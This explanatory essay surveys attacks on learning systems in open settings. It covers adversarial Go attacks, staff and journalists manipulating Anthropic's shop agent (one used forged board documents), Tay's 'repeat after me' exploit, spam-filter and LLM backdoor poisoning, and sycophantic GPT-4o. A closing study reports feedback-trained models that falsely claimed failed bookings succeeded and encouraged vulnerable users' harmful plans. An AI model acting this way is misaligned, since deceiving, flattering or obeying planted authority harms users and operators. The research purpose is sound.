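KataGo's developer had tried the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of the program's practice games started from positions with a ring attack under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker stopped winning, but modified versions of it succeeded again. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness. KataGo gave away two stones for nothing, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. Training this attacker took 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

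For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of attack and repair. In each round they trained the program against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, then trained a new attacker against the improved program. The final program lost only a few percent of its games against the earlier attackers, but it still lost to the ninth attacker and to one trained separately from the nine rounds.

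The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. The researchers trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at about the level of top human players, but ring attacks beat it too. Even the original attacker, which had never played the new program, won 2.5% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move.

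| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Positions the defended program examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Same version, attacker using the two-stone weakness | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on more attack positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair, ninth attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Same program, separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
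| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

All nine attackers in the second experiment used some form of ring. To a human player, the variants differ only slightly and are about equally easy to stop. The program learned to handle each variant it practised on, but not the general idea behind them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that always faces an opponent that has the same strength and judges positions the same way may never be punished for the mistakes they share.

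The nine rounds also show that a defence can look stronger than it is. Three of the intermediate programs seemed hard to beat because the attackers trained against them won fairly few games. The ninth attacker then beat every version, and the researchers concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck. Failed attacks are therefore hard to interpret, and the rule of three has no counterpart for them, because the next attacker may try something that none of the others tried.

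The defences did make attacks harder. After KataGo's first few months of practice on attack positions, Wang and colleagues needed about 1.5 times as much computing as for the original ring attack, and their improved attacker won only 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move. The separately trained attacker in the nine-round experiment won 81% at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a known, unchanging attack took little computing compared with finding it. Wang and colleagues thought that much more of this practice might eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much computing to be practical, and the later experiments have not ruled that out.

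Tseng and colleagues infer that if researchers can't make a vastly superhuman program robust in a game as self-contained as Go, robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open settings. I think that's plausible insofar as an open setting allows more possible attacks. But Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and the researchers could test a frozen copy as often as they liked, whereas the operator of a public service can limit attempts and change the system between them.

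### What invites people to search

The Go researchers had to build their attackers, but in an open setting people may search for inputs that cause failures without being asked. Sending a message to a chatbot takes almost no effort, and a failed attempt usually carries no penalty. Someone who tests a driverless car by stepping in front of it risks injury and a police report, whereas an anonymous chatbot user risks little more than a closed account. AI also reduces the effort an attempt takes, and Holder and colleagues warn that attacks are becoming harder to anticipate because attackers can use AI systems to find weaknesses in other AI systems.

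People also need a reason to look for these inputs, such as money, free goods or forbidden information. An audience can be enough, as it seems to have been for many of the users who provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. When an agent reads web pages or messages, anyone who writes that material can attempt prompt injection, even if they don't use the agent themselves.

Many people who each try briefly can find a weakness that any one of them would probably miss. Suppose a weakness takes 100 hours of attempts to find on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. One person who gives up after two hours has a 2% chance of finding it. If 70 people each try for two hours, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − e^(−1.4), or about 75%. A safeguard that makes the weakness ten times as hard to find cuts this to 13%, but if 2,000 people each try for two hours, the chance is 98%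 even with the safeguard.

A safeguard that stops nearly every individual who tries to get past it may still fail when many people try, and if someone finds an input that works and shares it, the others can use it too. Scale, which Tan and colleagues treat as separate from openness, therefore raises both the likelihood of failure and the possible harm here.

### A shop that customers could talk round

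Anthropic tested an agent on customers who had most of these incentives, though they were colleagues on a workplace chat rather than anonymous strangers. *Project Vend* describes how the company's language model, Claude, ran a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, did the physical work.

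Employees immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it was much easier to manipulate over money. Customers talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount because 99% of the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days.

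According to *AI Runs the Store*, from the newsletter AI Central, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800. The steepest drop came when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost because it had quoted prices without doing any research, so customers' bargaining doesn't explain the whole loss.

Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too ready to agree. It probably also mattered that a shop can refuse every request for a dangerous substance, while asking for a discount is a normal thing for a customer to do. Like the Go attackers, most of these customers succeeded by doing things the setting allowed.

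Anthropic reported on a second phase in *Project Vend* (2025). The company switched to newer Claude models, gave the agent customer records and a better web browser, and ensured it could always see what each item had cost. It also told the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and added a second AI agent as its manager. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop opened branches in New York and London.

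After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. It approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic gives more credit to the required checks than to the manager, which it thinks may even have been a hindrance.

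Anthropic added no new defences against manipulation in this phase, and several things changed at once, so the figures don't show how much harder the agent had become to exploit. The employees had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, so discounts may have dropped partly because they were looking less for ways to get them.

One employee proposed a contract that fixed the price of onions for later delivery, and both agents were ready to proceed until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. In a vote on the manager's name, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had backed one suggestion. The agent accepted this and announced that a member of staff was the new chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in.

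As interest inside the company faded, Anthropic looked for new attackers and offered the shop to a newsroom. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025, reprinted by To Vima) covers three weeks with two versions of the agent. The first version, which ran on the older model, followed its rules strictly while only a few people were in the chat. Then the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists. One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with the agent before it declared a day of free goods. A colleague then cited a made-up company rule, and every price went to zero.

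The agent also bought a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a Hebrew version of the same article, adds that the agent started with $1,000 and could eventually spend up to $80 on a purchase by itself. By this point the shop was more than $1,000 in the red. The headline gives the loss as hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the newspaper returned the console.

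The second version had a newer model and the AI manager, and for a while it rejected price cuts and special orders. Then the reporter who had sent the 140 messages came back with forged company documents in which the board suspended the manager's powers and all sales for profit. After some discussion between the two agents, the manager gave in and everything was free again. The second version may have been harder to manipulate than the first, since she needed forged documents and not just conversation, but one informal trial can't show how much harder.

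Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have lost track of its goals as the messages piled up. The head of Anthropic's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, said that the model had fewer guardrails than the public version. For both reasons, the trial may overstate how easily an ordinary user could mislead Claude, and later models may resist better.

More recent experience suggests that a crowd is still a problem for an agent even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that AI could already run a vending machine business. He also said the agent was very good at a single task but became somewhat overwhelmed when people asked it for a hundred things at once.

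## What happens when a system learns from the public

The people who beat KataGo found positions it played badly but did not change the program. If a system learns from its users, or from text that anyone can publish, outsiders can change the system itself, and the change affects everyone else who uses it.

### Microsoft's Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the manner of a flippant 19-year-old, on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The company had built it from public data and material written by its staff, including improvisational comedians. On launch day Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record its conversations to adapt its speech to each person and would get smarter the more people talked to it.

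Within hours, users had Tay posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, including Holocaust denial. Early on, someone on the message board 4chan had linked to Tay's account and urged readers to flood it with abuse, according to a later account in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI. Microsoft deleted many of the worst tweets and took Tay offline less than 24 hours after the launch. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reported that Tay had by then gained over 50,000 followers and sent more than 96,000 tweets.

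Microsoft's explanation shifted over the next two days. In a statement on the Thursday, quoted by Ingram (2016), the company attributed the problem to Tay's learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." In another statement that day, it blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On the Friday, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised and wrote that a group of people had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack. He took full responsibility for failing to foresee it.

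Lee also defended Microsoft's preparations. He wrote that the company had built in a lot of filtering, run studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. It had also released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014. PCWorld quoted Lee's claim that XiaoIce was "delighting" 40 million people there. He said Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent.

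### How much of it Tay had learned

The best-documented cause of Tay's slurs was a function that repeated any text a user sent after the words "repeat after me". *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* (Walker, 2016) reported this the day after Tay's launch. The function involved no learning, so a program that had it but never learned from users would have posted the same slurs.

Other offensive tweets were not repetitions. A news report from that week, also in the AI Incident Database, quotes an insult to Caitlyn Jenner that nobody had asked Tay to repeat. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". Tay may have picked up this language from trolls, as the database's later account says, but a program trained on public posts before its release could also have combined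 those words without their help. An MIT Technology Review reporter got an offensive reply about Taylor Swift on the first day with little provocation, which fits either explanation.

To find out whether the day's conversations caused Tay's answers, someone would have to put the same questions to a copy saved before the launch. If the copy gave similar answers, the conversations were not the cause. Without such a copy or Microsoft's logs, outsiders could only guess. It is well documented that Microsoft designed Tay to learn from conversations, but not that this learning produced the unprompted tweets in under a day. The common account that Tay learned indiscriminately from what people sent it, given for example in Harvard University's *TayTweets with Trolls*, goes further than the evidence.

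### Whether public learning is always vulnerable

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017) argue that Tay failed because of the nature of learning software, which they define as any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. The code of ordinary software is fixed at release, and somebody understands it well enough to trace and repair faults. Learning software keeps changing, typically inside a neural network that its developers cannot interpret, so they cannot know how it will behave once the public has used it. Wolf and colleagues conclude that such software always has a vulnerability of the kind Lee described and that developers should expect it. In their view, not knowing how a program will behave does not excuse the people who release it.

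They set out four imperatives for developers whose software learns directly from the public:

- Control the initial learning environment so that it reinforces good behaviour and isolates bad behaviour. They would have preferred an experiment with volunteers and regulated input.
- Support better law and regulation, including something like the review boards that approve university research on people.
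- Be exceptionally open and humble about what nobody knows about the system.
- Add safeguards beyond those for other software, with more testing, more filtering and a longer wait before the public feels any effect.

One proposed better model is Candid, a social media platform whose learning software scored users' posts and withheld those beyond a cut-off. The software also learned from conversation, but it published nothing of its own, so a mistake affected one person's post rather than a large audience. This limits the harm from a bad output, but people can still corrupt what the software learns, and a corrupted filter can silence legitimate posts.

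Wolf and colleagues also think that people at Microsoft should have checked Tay's output before the public saw it, at least for the first day. The attackers would then not have known whether they were succeeding, so they could not have used partial successes to find a working attack quickly. At ten seconds a tweet, checking 96,000 tweets takes about 267 hours, which is roughly a dozen people working at all times for a day. Microsoft could easily have afforded that for one day, but could hardly have kept it up for a service on XiaoIce's scale.

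Lee's defence that Microsoft had filtered and stress-tested Tay does not refute Wolf and colleagues' argument. Participants in a company's user study have little reason to attack the product, and tests before release only cover the system as it was before it learned from the public. But the repeat function was a fixed feature that a tester could have found by typing three words. Ordinary testing should have caught it, so Tay is a weaker example of the dangers of learning than Wolf and colleagues suggest.

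XiaoIce is a harder case for them. The Harvard account says it also learned from users. If so, it had the same vulnerability as Tay, yet it had been talking to the public for about two years, and Microsoft was pleased enough with it to build Tay. Fortune put its users at 15 million and Lee at 40 million. XiaoIce may have met fewer people who wanted to exploit the vulnerability, or given them a smaller audience. A good record also does not rule out a weakness, as KataGo's years in public use showed. And the good reports of XiaoIce came largely from Microsoft and cover only the period up to early 2016.

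XiaoIce's record also weakens Microsoft's defence. Microsoft relied on that record, which showed how Chinese users treated a chatbot, when it released another to a different public on American social media.

The argument is sound in a limited form. If strangers' input can change a system's behavior, some strangers can change it for the worse. How much they can change it depends on how the system learns, which developers can control.

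### How data poisoning works

Data poisoning means supplying training data in order to change what a system learns. A typical attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker finds a source of training data that outsiders can add to, such as product ratings, incoming email, conversations with a chatbot or public web pages.
2. The attacker decides how the system should change and writes examples that will push it that way.
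3. The attacker submits the examples, perhaps through many accounts so that they do not stand out.
4. The developers train the system. Unless something marks the planted examples as suspect, the algorithm fits them along with the rest.
5. The developers put the changed system into use, where it affects people who had no contact with the attacker.

A rating site is a simple example, because it learns a single number for each product. Suppose 1,000 honest buyers rate a product from 1 to 5 and their ratings average 2. An attacker adds 100 ratings of 5. The sum of the ratings rises from 2,000 to 2,500 and the number of ratings to 1,100, so the mean rises to 2.27. If the site did not limit the scale, a single rating of one million, instead of the 100 ratings of 5, would have raised the mean to about 1,001.

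The median, which is the middle rating when all the ratings are sorted, is harder to move than the mean. Suppose the honest ratings were 300 ones, 450 twos, 200 threes and 50 fours. The median is 2, and it is still 2 after the attacker adds 100 fives. A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest tenth of the ratings and averages the rest, rises from 1.94 to 2.10. Statisticians call such measures robust because an extreme value affects them little more than a moderate one does, so the attacker needs many ratings rather than a few extreme ones.

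An attacker with enough fake ratings can still control the median. In this example, 501 fives move the median to 3, and 1,001 move it to 5. The mean reaches 3 with 500, so the median is no better against an attack of that size. It can be worse than the mean when honest opinion is divided. If 500 buyers give a 1 and 500 give a 3, the mean and the median are both 2, and 100 hostile fives move the mean to 2.27 but the median to 3. A product with only ten honest ratings needs just 11 fake fives to set its median at 5. Robust averages can also suppress honest minorities. If a product injures one buyer in 50, the injured buyers' ratings of 1 barely affect the median.

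Taking the median protects an overall rating only when honest ratings clearly outnumber hostile ones. A learning system picks up thousands of separate associations, and for many of them it has few or no honest examples.

### Poisoning a spam filter

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated this on a working product long before Tay. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), they attacked SpamBayes, an email filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on the mail it receives, so anyone who can email the organisation can supply training data.

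SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 and 1:

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are how many of each contain the word w. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines the scores of the words that best distinguish spam from legitimate mail into a single score for the message. By default, it labels a message legitimate if this score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure otherwise.

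Suppose the training data has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "project" appears in 500 of the legitimate ones and 50 of the spam. Its spam score is 0.09. An attacker then sends 100 emails that each contain an entire dictionary, and the filter learns from them as spam. The score of "project" rises to 0.23. The score of "estuary", which had appeared in 20 legitimate messages and no spam, rises from 0 to 0.83 before the adjustment for rare words. The attack raises the scores of rare words more because fewer legitimate messages contain them.

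In the experiments, the attackers used the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of online discussions. When they controlled 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, which Nelson and colleagues judged enough to make the filter useless. The attack messages were very long, so they made up far more than 1% of the words. Every attack message was correctly labeled as spam, so checking the labels would not have exposed the attack.

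The researchers also tried to block a particular email, as a company might do to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer. They sent 300 spam messages containing words they guessed would be in that email. When they guessed 30% of its words correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the 20 emails they targeted.

One defence tested each incoming message before the spam filter learned from it. It trained small filters with and without the message, and rejected the message if including it made a filter noticeably worse at sorting known mail. This caught every dictionary email in the test without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it could not distinguish the targeted attack emails from ordinary spam, because they were meant to make the filter misclassify an email that had not yet arrived.

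### Learning from helpers and ignoring trolls

Developers can also judge the people who supply the data. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2022) examines how a system could learn from helpful users while ignoring trolls. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages from examples that users had labelled safe or unsafe. The messages came from paid workers, and the researchers simulated the trolls by changing labels, so they knew which labels were wrong. Each simulated user supplied about ten messages, and in the main tests half the users were trolls.

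To find suspect labels, the researchers split the data into parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other parts and used it to predict the labels in the one left out. The simplest method removed every example whose label disagreed with the prediction. A better method removed all examples from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, and only the suspect examples from everyone else. The table gives the final classifier's error rates, with perfect removal of the wrong labels as the best achievable result.

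| Training method | No trolls | Trolls who reverse 80% of labels | Trolls who mark everything safe | Trolls who send only subtle abuse, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use all the data | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove suspect examples | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove suspect users and examples | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Judging users works because a troll usually misbehaves more than once. A troll who opened a new account for each message would have no record to judge, and the experiment did not include this case.

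None of the methods did better than ordinary training against trolls who sent only subtle abuse and marked it safe, and most did worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the data held no correctly labelled examples of such abuse. The models meant to catch the wrong labels had learned from the same data.

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could rate each reply with a thumbs up or down, and a safety classifier checked both their messages and the bot's replies. Unlike Tay, the bot was to learn through later releases trained on the collected conversations, which gave its developers time to examine the data first.

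*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 30% of users held adversarial or toxic conversations, by a cut-off that the researchers call fairly arbitrary. When a smaller version of the bot was trained to imitate everything users had written, the share of its replies that an automatic judge rated good fell from 83.3% to 79.0%.

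Ratings were more useful than imitation. A model trained on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public agreed with independent judges 80.7% of the time about whether a reply was good. Discarding ratings from users who disagreed too often with the model's predictions raised agreement only to 82.0%. Training on about 23,000 labels from paid workers resulted in 88.8% agreement, and using both sources resulted in 89.2%. Filtering may have helped so little because there was little sabotage to remove. Xu and colleagues found that much of the feedback seemed genuine, even from people who were abusive in conversation.

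The updated chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, produced good replies 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the original. So a company can learn from a public that includes many trolls, at least if it pays people to check a sample and doesn't simply copy what users write. The trolls also helped, because their conversations gave the developers realistic attacks for training the next safety classifier. But these users had not coordinated to corrupt the ratings, and a group that did might have had much more effect.

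### Poisoning the text that language models learn from

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, so a model can learn from strangers even if it doesn't change during use. Wolf and colleagues define learning software by what happens during use, but an attacker can also influence a model before then, by publishing pages that a developer later collects for training.

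Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. This made large models look safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to write more to reach the same percentage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models learned from proportionally more text.

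The researchers planted a backdoor, unwanted behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments. A model that learned the association would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Ordinary tests would reveal this only if they happened to include the trigger.

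The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), or 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model. Poisoning 0.1% of that text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

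The earlier examples suggest why the clean text offers so little protection. A thousand honest ratings of a product dilute a hundred fake ones, but no clean page contains the trigger followed by something sensible, so adding more clean pages doesn't counteract the attacker's text. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

The number of planted examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a language model into an assistant. The researchers planted examples in which a model answered harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success, and the models behaved normally without the trigger.

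These results leave open whether 250 web pages could corrupt a commercial assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives later safety training, and earlier findings on this are inconclusive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. More complicated behaviour may take more documents to plant, and the largest model they trained is small by current standards.

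If the number of documents needed for an attack stays nearly constant, attacks become easier as training sets grow, because there are more places to plant the same few documents. But the attacker has to commit to the documents in advance, while developers can inspect the data before training and the model afterwards. A filter should find random gibberish fairly easily, but a backdoor written in fluent, plausible text would be much harder to spot without knowing the trigger.

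## How a system's own outputs change what it learns next

Training data can mislead a learning system even if nobody has tampered with them. In a feedback loop, people respond to what the system does, and their responses become training data that change how the next version acts. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes a video site that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently. Visitors watch these videos more, partly because of their placement, and the next version learns from that viewing. In other loops, acting on a prediction makes it less accurate. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear and recommends it, drivers may jam it.

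In a feedback loop, releasing a new version of a system changes the data it receives. Designers can't collect this data beforehand, because it doesn't exist until people have used the new version. Other changes come from outside the system, as when a news story prompts people to send a chatbot new kinds of request.

### When repeated retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

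Ordinary machine learning looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss (a measure of error) on data from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model in use and write it D(θ). Engineers collect data while version t is running, then fit version t + 1 to them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here ℓ is the loss and Z is an example. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Whether retraining reaches one depends on three numbers:

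- ε limits how strongly the model influences the data. Moving the parameters by a distance d shifts the distribution of the data by at most εd.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The more sharply the loss curves, the more firmly the data pin down the best parameters.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change.

One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. When ε < γ/β, this factor is below one, so retraining converges on a single stable model from any starting point. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that if any one of the conditions is dropped, there are cases in which retraining never converges.

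Suppose the video site predicts the average viewing time of one video in minutes. People watch for 10 minutes whatever the site does, plus half a minute for every minute predicted, because a high prediction earns the video a better place. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction is the average of the latest data, so each new value is 10 plus half the last:

θₜ₊₁ = 10 + ½θₜ

The predictions start at 0 and rise to 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, halving their distance from 20 each time. For squared error β equals γ, so the condition is ε < 1, and here ε is ½. The final prediction is accurate because people do watch for 20 minutes, so a designer who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong, even though the site's own promotion accounts for half of that time.

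If the influence is 1.2 instead of one half, the predictions are 0, 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they pass 1,000 minutes at the seventeenth retraining. A stable value still exists, at −50, but each retraining moves the prediction 20% further from it. On a real site the growth would stop when visitors ran out of time, and the prediction would then reflect that limit more than the video's appeal.

Retraining can also fail to settle if people's responses change abruptly. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below one half and 0 when it is above. Retraining on the latest outcome then makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common wherever an institution acts on a cutoff. For example, schools often give extra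 help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and in Wisconsin the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory in a simulation based on the records of 18,357 borrowers. A bank repeatedly retrained its model of who would default, and applicants adjusted three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. The model stabilized within a few rounds of retraining when applicants could change these features only a little, but did not stabilize when they could change them a lot.

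### Ways to steady the loop

Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can stop the runaway growth. A penalty of strength δ divides each new value by 1 + δ. With an influence of 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the predictions start at 0, 6.7, 12 and 16.3, and eventually settle at 33.3. They are no longer accurate, since people shown a prediction of 33.3 would watch for 50 minutes. But if promotion influences every video equally, the predictions still rank the videos by their own appeal.

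That condition is hard to meet. Suppose people would watch video A for 10 minutes without promotion, and each minute the site predicts adds half a minute of viewing. Video B would get only 8 minutes without promotion, but each predicted minute adds 0.8. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 20 minutes for A and 40 for B, so the site ranks the less appealing video higher. Hardt's equations allow predictions to affect some videos more than others, and retraining can still settle, but possibly on the wrong ranking.

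Designers can also measure the influence. In the runaway example, the first retraining raises the prediction by 10 and the second by 12, a ratio of 1.2. Two retrainings are therefore enough to reveal the problem if nothing else changes in the meantime, but in an open environment something else usually does.

Farina and Perdomo avoid assumptions about how people respond by spreading use across several versions of the model. Retraining on all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest, is one way to produce suitable versions. In the example that alternated between 0 and 1, this gives 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching one half. They guarantee that no single model would have had a noticeably lower error on the data these versions produced, though a different model might have produced better data.

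### Why a stable model can be a bad one

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which repeated retraining meets the condition for convergence but converges on the model with the highest error, when each model is judged on the data it produces. Retraining on that model's data returns the same model, so engineers see nothing in the data that would lead them to change it.

Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends on the prediction to show the difference between a stable model and the best one. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time when the model predicts a 50% chance of heads, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the true chance by 0.3 points. The stable prediction is about 64%, because the coin then lands heads about 64% of the time. But a prediction of 75% has a slightly lower average squared error (0.225 instead of 0.230), even though the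 coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time. The error is lower because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

Ordinary retraining doesn't lead to the exaggerated prediction, because each round treats the existing data as fixed. A system trained on the results of its own actions can learn an equivalent strategy, since influencing people may be the easiest way to improve its score. Developers who train chatbots on users' ratings run this risk.

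### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Its replies also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Within days, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial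 by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Changing the weights can have this effect even if users' tastes stay the same. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. The main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer wins 0.74 to 0.58 if ratings count for 20% of the total, but the flattering answer wins 0.70 to 0.65 if they count for half.

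Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the user trial's results and later called this the wrong decision.

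The trial was weak evidence because OpenAI judged it by ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update had trained the model partly to earn good ratings, so good ratings in the trial were likely whether or not the answers had improved. Of the evidence OpenAI describes, only the testers' impressions both came from outside the feedback loop and reflected the change.

By Sunday 27 April it was clear to OpenAI that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the standing instructions given to the model, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised several changes in procedure:

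- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when the measurements look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision.
- Some users can volunteer to try a version and comment on it before its general release.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and describes their known limitations.

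In its first account, OpenAI had also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could reduce the reward for flattery that people later regret, but people can remain satisfied with advice that harms them.

Researchers disagree about how much of the sycophancy in language models comes from people's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines every saved stage of training in fully open models and finds that sycophancy arises mainly before training on preferences, when models learn from general text and from examples of good answers. The study warns that blaming users' preferences draws attention away from developers' decisions. According to the review of earlier work in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), one study found sycophancy in models that had learned only from general text, but a later check did not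 find it in OpenAI's models of that kind. Other work links it to training on preferences. Even if sycophancy starts earlier, later training can strengthen it, and the previous version of GPT-4o was noticeably less sycophantic. But OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a test that isolates the effect of the ratings.

### When only a few users are easy to influence

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the loop for several rounds in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used simulated users, partly because the experiment could have harmed real people. In each round, a language model talked to the users, another model rated the replies as the users would, and the researchers trained the first model on the highest- and lowest-rated replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety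 training.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users talked about wanting to take drugs or commit violence and rewarded the model for encouraging them, it learned to do so. In political conversations it learned to agree with extreme views. In another test, the model tried to book a ticket and received an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

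At first all the simulated users rewarded bad replies. The researchers then repeated the therapy-like conversations with only 2% of users rewarding them. The model learned to recognise these users from background details, such as signs that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, and encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This behaviour resembles a backdoor, although nobody planted it. The effect did not depend on the details describing these users as gullible. Ratings from the other 98% did not prevent the harmful behaviour, because those users received good advice and rated it accordingly.

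Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were easy to influence, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original model's. A random sample of 150 conversations with the simulated population would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such user. Williams and colleagues recommend checking conversations from the population that supplied the training data, since a general test may not include the people the model has learned to treat differently.

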